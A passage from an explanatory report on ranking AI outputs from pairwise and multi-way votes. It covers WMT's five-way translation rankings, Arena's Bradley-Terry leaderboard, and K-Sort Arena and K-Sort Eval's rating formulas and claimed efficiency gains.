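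These rewards are twice the round-robin win rates minus one. GRPO's formula cancels the doubling and the subtraction, so the rewards and the win rates give the same advantages, apart from a small extra reward that *RankBuffer* gives for correct formatting. A single list call that returned the same order would also produce these advantages. If the judge is consistent, the extra pair calls add nothing to the reward, so they are useful only for averaging out mistakes.

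Evenly spaced rewards can reinforce an arbitrary order, like the strict rankings in the GraphDPO experiments, because four almost identical responses receive the same spread of rewards as four very different ones. A round robin that allows ties avoids this, because if every comparison is a tie, all the win rates are equal and no response gains an advantage. But a judge that calls most pairs a tie would provide little to learn from. A judge that always chose the first response would reward responses for their position in the prompt. Judging each pair in both orders removes that reward but doubles the number of calls.

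## Ranking whole systems from two-way and multi-way votes

A leaderboard combines many votes on individual responses into one score for each AI system. Ranking several responses per vote means fewer votes are needed, but it isn't clear that it reduces the total work. WMT, an annual machine translation competition, had people rank five translations at a time for years before switching to scores. Arena, the best-known chatbot leaderboard, compares responses in pairs. K-Sort Arena, which ranks image and video generators, shows voters four outputs at once, but showing four instead of two accounts for only about a factor of two in its claimed 16.3-fold speed-up.

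### From votes on responses to scores for systems

A leaderboard estimates far fewer scores than a reward model does, and has many votes for each. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 reports over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, or roughly 15,000 appearances per model.

A single vote is weak evidence of which system is better, because it also depends on the prompt, the particular responses and the voter. *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme, 2014) describes a model by Hopkins and May that separates some of these influences. Each system has an average quality, each translation varies randomly around that average, and the annotator judges each translation with some random error. If the two judgments are close enough, the annotator declares a tie. With the paper's settings, a system that is 0.5 points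 better on average wins 50% of comparisons, ties 24% and loses 26%. Even an annotator with perfect judgment would prefer the weaker system 8% of the time, because it sometimes produces the better translation.

Leaderboard models of this kind predict the same outcome for a given pair of systems on every prompt. On WMT's 2013 judgments, which had three possible outcomes, the best such prediction for each pair would have been right only 52.5% of the time.

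More votes average out this noise, but the result still depends on the mix of prompts. If system A wins 80% of comparisons on coding prompts and 40% on all others, it wins 60% overall when half the prompts are about code, and 48% when a fifth are.

### WMT's five-way rankings

In 2013, up to 19 machine translation systems competed in a single language pair, too many for anyone to rank at once. According to *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2013), annotators saw a source sentence, a human reference translation and the output of five randomly chosen systems, which they ranked from best to worst, with ties allowed. The organisers then split each ranking into ten pairs. Sakaguchi and colleagues say this was done to collect data faster.

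The organisers changed their method for turning these pairs into scores several times. Until 2011, a tie counted as a success for both systems, so a system with 40 wins, 10 losses and 50 ties scored 90% and its opponent 60%. In 2012 and 2013 they dropped ties. Both methods could favour a system that happened to face weak opponents. From 2014 they used TrueSkill, a rating method developed for online games, which estimates each system's ability and the uncertainty of that estimate. Ratings change more when a win is unexpected or when the ratings are uncertain.

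Agreement between annotators was modest throughout. The table gives the average Cohen's kappa for the pairs implied by the rankings, from *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016).

| Year | Two annotators | Same annotator, judging again |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 2013 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 2014 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 2015 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
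| 2016 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The low figure for 2013 is largely due to crowd workers, who supplied about two thirds of the judgments that year. Their agreement averaged 0.26 over the ten language pairs, compared with 0.40 among researchers. From 2014 the organisers used only researchers.

These figures don't show whether ranking five translations made people less reliable, because WMT had no comparable group that judged translations in pairs. There is some evidence from a separate 2016 contest on translating computer help texts. Two of its language pairs had only two systems, so annotators compared just two translations at a time, and agreement was 0.45 and 0.48. For language pairs with four or more systems, agreement ranged from 0.26 to 0.59. The 0.59 came from a language pair with four systems, one of them far better than the rest, so differences in quality may affect agreement more than the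 number of translations does.

### What a five-way ranking was worth

By the earlier calculation, a ranking of five equally good responses is worth 5.4 separate comparisons when trained with a joint loss, and 5 when split into pairs. Sakaguchi and colleagues' experiment allows a rough check of these figures against human judgments. They fitted TrueSkill to different amounts of the 2013 data and measured how often it correctly predicted the results of other comparisons.

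| Votes used | Accuracy with pairs | Accuracy with rankings of five |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 47.9% | 49.2% |
| 800 | 48.3% | 49.5% |
| 1,600 | 49.3% | 49.5% |
| 6,400 | 49.5% | 49.8% |

About 400 rankings did as well as 1,600 pairs, so one ranking was worth roughly four comparisons. A ranking contained five translations and a pair contained two, which would make rankings 1.6 times as efficient per translation. This estimate is imprecise because the accuracies are so close together. The pairs also came from five-way rankings, so the annotators always saw five translations. The experiment therefore tests how much information rankings contain, but not whether people judge more carefully when they see only two texts.

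When both methods instead had the same number of implied pairs, rankings did worse. With 400 pairs, accuracy was 45.9% for rankings of five and 47.9% for separate pairs, as one would expect if pairs from the same ranking overlap.

TrueSkill can also choose which systems to compare next. Sakaguchi and colleagues picked a system, such as the one with the most uncertain rating, then chose its opponent with probability proportional to exp(−difference in ratings). An equally rated opponent was 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one rated a point higher or lower. Early matches covered all pairs fairly evenly, while later ones concentrated on systems with similar ratings. For French-English, 25,000 comparisons were enough to separate the systems into groups of reasonable size, compared with the 80,000 collected in 2013. Raw win rates would be misleading with this method, because a strong system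 that mostly meets strong opponents may win only half its matches.

### Why WMT switched to scores

In 2016, WMT tested direct assessment alongside the official rankings. Crowd workers saw one translation at a time and scored from 0 to 100 how well it expressed the meaning of the reference. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues give several reasons for the trial. Scores measure absolute quality, and a system can't gain or lose from being shown beside particular translations. The simpler task also let the organisers drop the 30-word sentence limit used for rankings.

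The organisers also hoped to save researchers' time. In the slides *Direct Assessment*, Graham (2016) estimated that ranking took about eight hours of work per system and scoring about two and a half, and conservatively put the saving at half. Most of the expected saving came from needing fewer judgments, with 500 scored translations per system replacing about 1,500 ranked ones. Scoring a translation was only slightly faster than ranking it. Annotators took about half an hour to score 100 translations, or 18 seconds each, and 5 minutes and 12 seconds to complete three rankings of five, or 21 seconds per translation.

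That estimate leaves out discarded work, and quality checks rejected about half of the crowd workers' scores for meaning. On the other hand, the organisers merged identical translations before the ranking task but not before the scoring task, which gave rankings an advantage. Merging raised the number of implied comparisons in 2016 from 324,990 to 569,287 without any extra judgments.

The two methods gave very similar results for whole systems, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.997 across seven language pairs. Bansal and colleagues found that scores and choices often contradict each other on individual responses. However, much of that inconsistency can average out over hundreds of judgments.

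WMT made direct assessment its official method in 2017 but has since moved to methods in which annotators mark errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes two of these, MQM and error span annotation (ESA), as WMT's de facto gold standards. MQM calculates a score from the type and severity of each error, while ESA is the mark-and-score method described earlier. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the 2025 campaign used ESA to evaluate systems, typically 18 per language pair.

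Side-by-side judgments may be returning, though not necessarily as rankings. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on annotation software, cites the forthcoming WMT26 report with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Zouhar and colleagues also used "contrastive" to describe translators scoring several translations on one screen.

### Arena's anonymous pairs

Arena started in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Its current rules, in *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (updated on 20 November 2026), still use pairs. A user enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes. The site then reveals the names and draws new models for the next response. Users who continue the conversation before voting keep the same two models. The vote options described earlier, including a tie and "both are bad", don't record how much better the winner is.

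According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to all these votes, giving each AI model one score that accounts for the strength of its opponents. If model A wins 73% of its votes against a model with a score of 0, its score is 1. If model B wins only 50% against a model with a score of 2, its score is 2, so it ranks above A despite its lower win rate. Arena can also add terms for features of writing style to the Bradley-Terry model.

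Arena adopted Bradley-Terry in December 2023, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). It had previously used Elo, which adjusts two ratings after each vote, so the order of the votes affects the result. The Michigan article describes a study in which Bradley-Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, which tracks the uncertainty of each rating, was more consistent when the numbers differed. Arena's rankings therefore depend on how it distributes votes among models as well as how it fits the scores. Ties matter less, since Tang and colleagues found that ignoring them when updating ratings improved predictions only slightly.

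Companies can also test unreleased models on Arena under codenames. If a company tests ten equally good versions, releases the one with the highest score and keeps that score, it will be about 8 rating points too high on average, assuming a standard error of 5 points for each version. A new set of votes after release would remove this bias.

Design Arena, which compares AI-made designs, uses pairwise votes to rank four models on each prompt. After two initial battles, the winners face each other, as do the losers, and a fifth battle decides second and third place. Design Arena also fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results. The five votes come from one user and compare the same four outputs, so a fit that treats them as independent will make the scores look too certain.

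### How K-Sort Arena updates its ratings

In *K-Sort Arena*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that people can judge several images or videos quickly. Users enter a prompt, see four outputs from unnamed models, and either pick the best or rank all four. Both modes allow ties.

The paper counts a best-only choice as three comparisons and a full ranking as six. If the outputs are equally good, the earlier calculation puts them at 1.5 and 3.8 comparisons. The paper measures efficiency per click, which ignores the time spent looking at the outputs. Because a ranking gives six comparisons in four clicks, the paper rates it 1.5 times as efficient as a pairwise vote. If a ranking is worth only 3.8 comparisons, that advantage disappears, and any time saved has to come from showing the prompt once or from judging images quickly.

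Each model i has an estimated ability μ_i and an uncertainty σ_i. A further quantity, β_i, allows for noise in the votes. After a ranking, the new estimate is

μ_i + σ_i² × [sum of V((μ_i − μ_q)/c)/c over models q that i beat − sum of V((μ_q − μ_i)/c)/c over models q that beat i],

where c² = σ_i² + σ_q² + β_i² + β_q². The function V(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x divided by the area to its left. It is large when x is negative, so beating a higher-rated model brings a large gain.

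Suppose four models have equal ratings and every σ and β is 1. Each win adds 0.40 and each loss subtracts 0.40, so the four ratings change by +1.20, +0.40, −0.40 and −1.20. This treats the winner's three victories as separate evidence, although all three depend on the same image. An exact calculation under the same assumptions gives changes of +0.73, +0.21, −0.21 and −0.73. The paper's formula also reduces each variance σ² by 48%, while the exact calculation reduces it by 29% on average. The formula therefore reduces uncertainty too quickly, which affects the leaderboard because it ranks models by μ − 3σ to penalise uncertain ratings.

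K-Sort Arena first selects the model with the fewest comparisons, then chooses three opponents for it. The paper gives each possible opponent a value of

|difference in scores| + α × √(log n / number of previous meetings),

where n is the total number of comparisons and α is usually 1. The second term favours opponents the model has rarely met. After 1,000 comparisons, it is 2.6 for a pair that has met once and 0.3 for one that has met 100 times. The first term, as printed, favours opponents of very different strength, but the text says the aim is to match similar models. The formula is presumably missing a minus sign.

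### Where the 16.3-fold speed-up comes from

K-Sort Arena's main result comes from simulated votes on 50 models with a known order. Elo with random pairs took 11,692 votes to settle on the correct order, while K-Sort Arena took 716. But the two systems differed in rating method and choice of opponents as well as in the number of outputs per vote.

In the paper's separate tests of each change, which used K-Sort Arena's matchmaking to compare vote sizes, rankings from four-way votes converged about twice as fast as those from pairs, and six-way votes brought little further benefit. The remaining factor of about eight must therefore come from the new rating method and matchmaking, both of which also work with pairs. A four-way vote shows twice as many images as a pair, so halving the number of votes leaves the total number of images shown unchanged.

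Elo is also a weak baseline. Arena had already replaced it with Bradley-Terry, which the paper did not test. When every simulated vote matched the true order, the new rating method still took about 1,500 pairwise votes, while binary insertion would need at most 237. Real votes are too noisy for binary insertion to be practical, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the algorithm.

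When the researchers added one new model to a ranking of 50, their method needed about 30 simulated votes to place it. This is useful for a leaderboard that keeps adding models, but the paper doesn't show how much the four-way votes contributed to this result.

### Images at a glance, answers at length

The supplement to *K-Sort Arena* tests the premise that images are quick to compare. Ten trained participants judged two, four or six images with prompts of about 20 or 120 tokens. The researchers considered the extra effort for four images acceptable and found that it mattered less with long prompts, because participants spent more of their time reading. The study did not include text responses, so it doesn't show that images suit multi-way votes better than text does.

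WMT's annotators ranked five sentences in under two minutes, including the time to read the source and reference, so multi-way votes can work for short texts too. Chatbot answers are harder to rank this way because they are long. In Meta's chats, four responses take almost twice as much reading as two. If four-way votes only halve the number of votes needed, as in the K-Sort Arena simulation, they would save almost no reading. They would save more if each ranking were worth the theoretical 3.8 comparisons, but Arena's volunteers come with their own questions and may not be willing to read four long answers carefully.

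K-Sort Arena's early voters were professors and graduate students in visual generation, trained to give equal weight to how well an output matched the prompt and how good it looked. Their votes may be more careful than the general public's but may also reflect different tastes.

### K-Sort Eval's AI judge

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *K-Sort Eval*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, replace most new human votes with an AI judge. They start with 500 sets of images and 300 sets of videos from K-Sort Arena, each with four outputs and a human ranking. To evaluate a new model, they repeat the following steps:

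1. Choose a set whose four models have ratings close to the new model's but differ from one another.
2. Generate an output from the new model for the same prompt.
3. Have the judge rank all five outputs in random order, to reduce position bias.
4. Compare the judge's order of the four old outputs with the human order, and give the update less weight if they disagree.

The weight is 1 / (1 + exp(−5ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's order of the old outputs and the human order. The weight is 0.99 if the orders match, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 0.01 if the judge reverses the human order. The usual update to the estimated ability is then multiplied by this weight. Because the weight depends only on the old outputs, it can be high even when the judge is wrong about the new one.

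The printed formula for uncertainty cuts the variance at least in half at a weight of 0.5, even though the judge's order of the old outputs is unrelated to the human order at that weight. Evaluation stops when σ falls below 0.75, so the formula would end some evaluations too early. In the experiments, however, the correction increased the number of runs, so the software may use a different formula.

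More than 90% of evaluations took fewer than 90 runs. K-Sort Eval ranked the image model FLUX.1-dev fifth after 81 runs, with a score of 28.86. Human votes in K-Sort Arena also placed it fifth, with a score of 28.83. Without the correction, the model rose to third. It stayed fifth when the choice of sets was removed, but the evaluation needed all 500 runs. The researchers did not test the judge on pairs, so the low number of runs can't be attributed to five-way rankings.

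The close match with human votes is also less independent than it looks, because Li, Li and colleagues kept only human rankings that had a correlation above 0.75 with K-Sort Arena's leaderboard, then tested models from that same leaderboard. Without ties, only 4 of the 24 possible orders of four models pass this filter: the leaderboard's own order and the three that swap two adjacent models. For all five image models in the main test, the scores from the AI judge and from human votes differed by less than 0.1, far less than the uncertainty of 0.75 at which evaluation stops. A stronger test would rate new models with the AI judge first and collect human votes on them afterwards.
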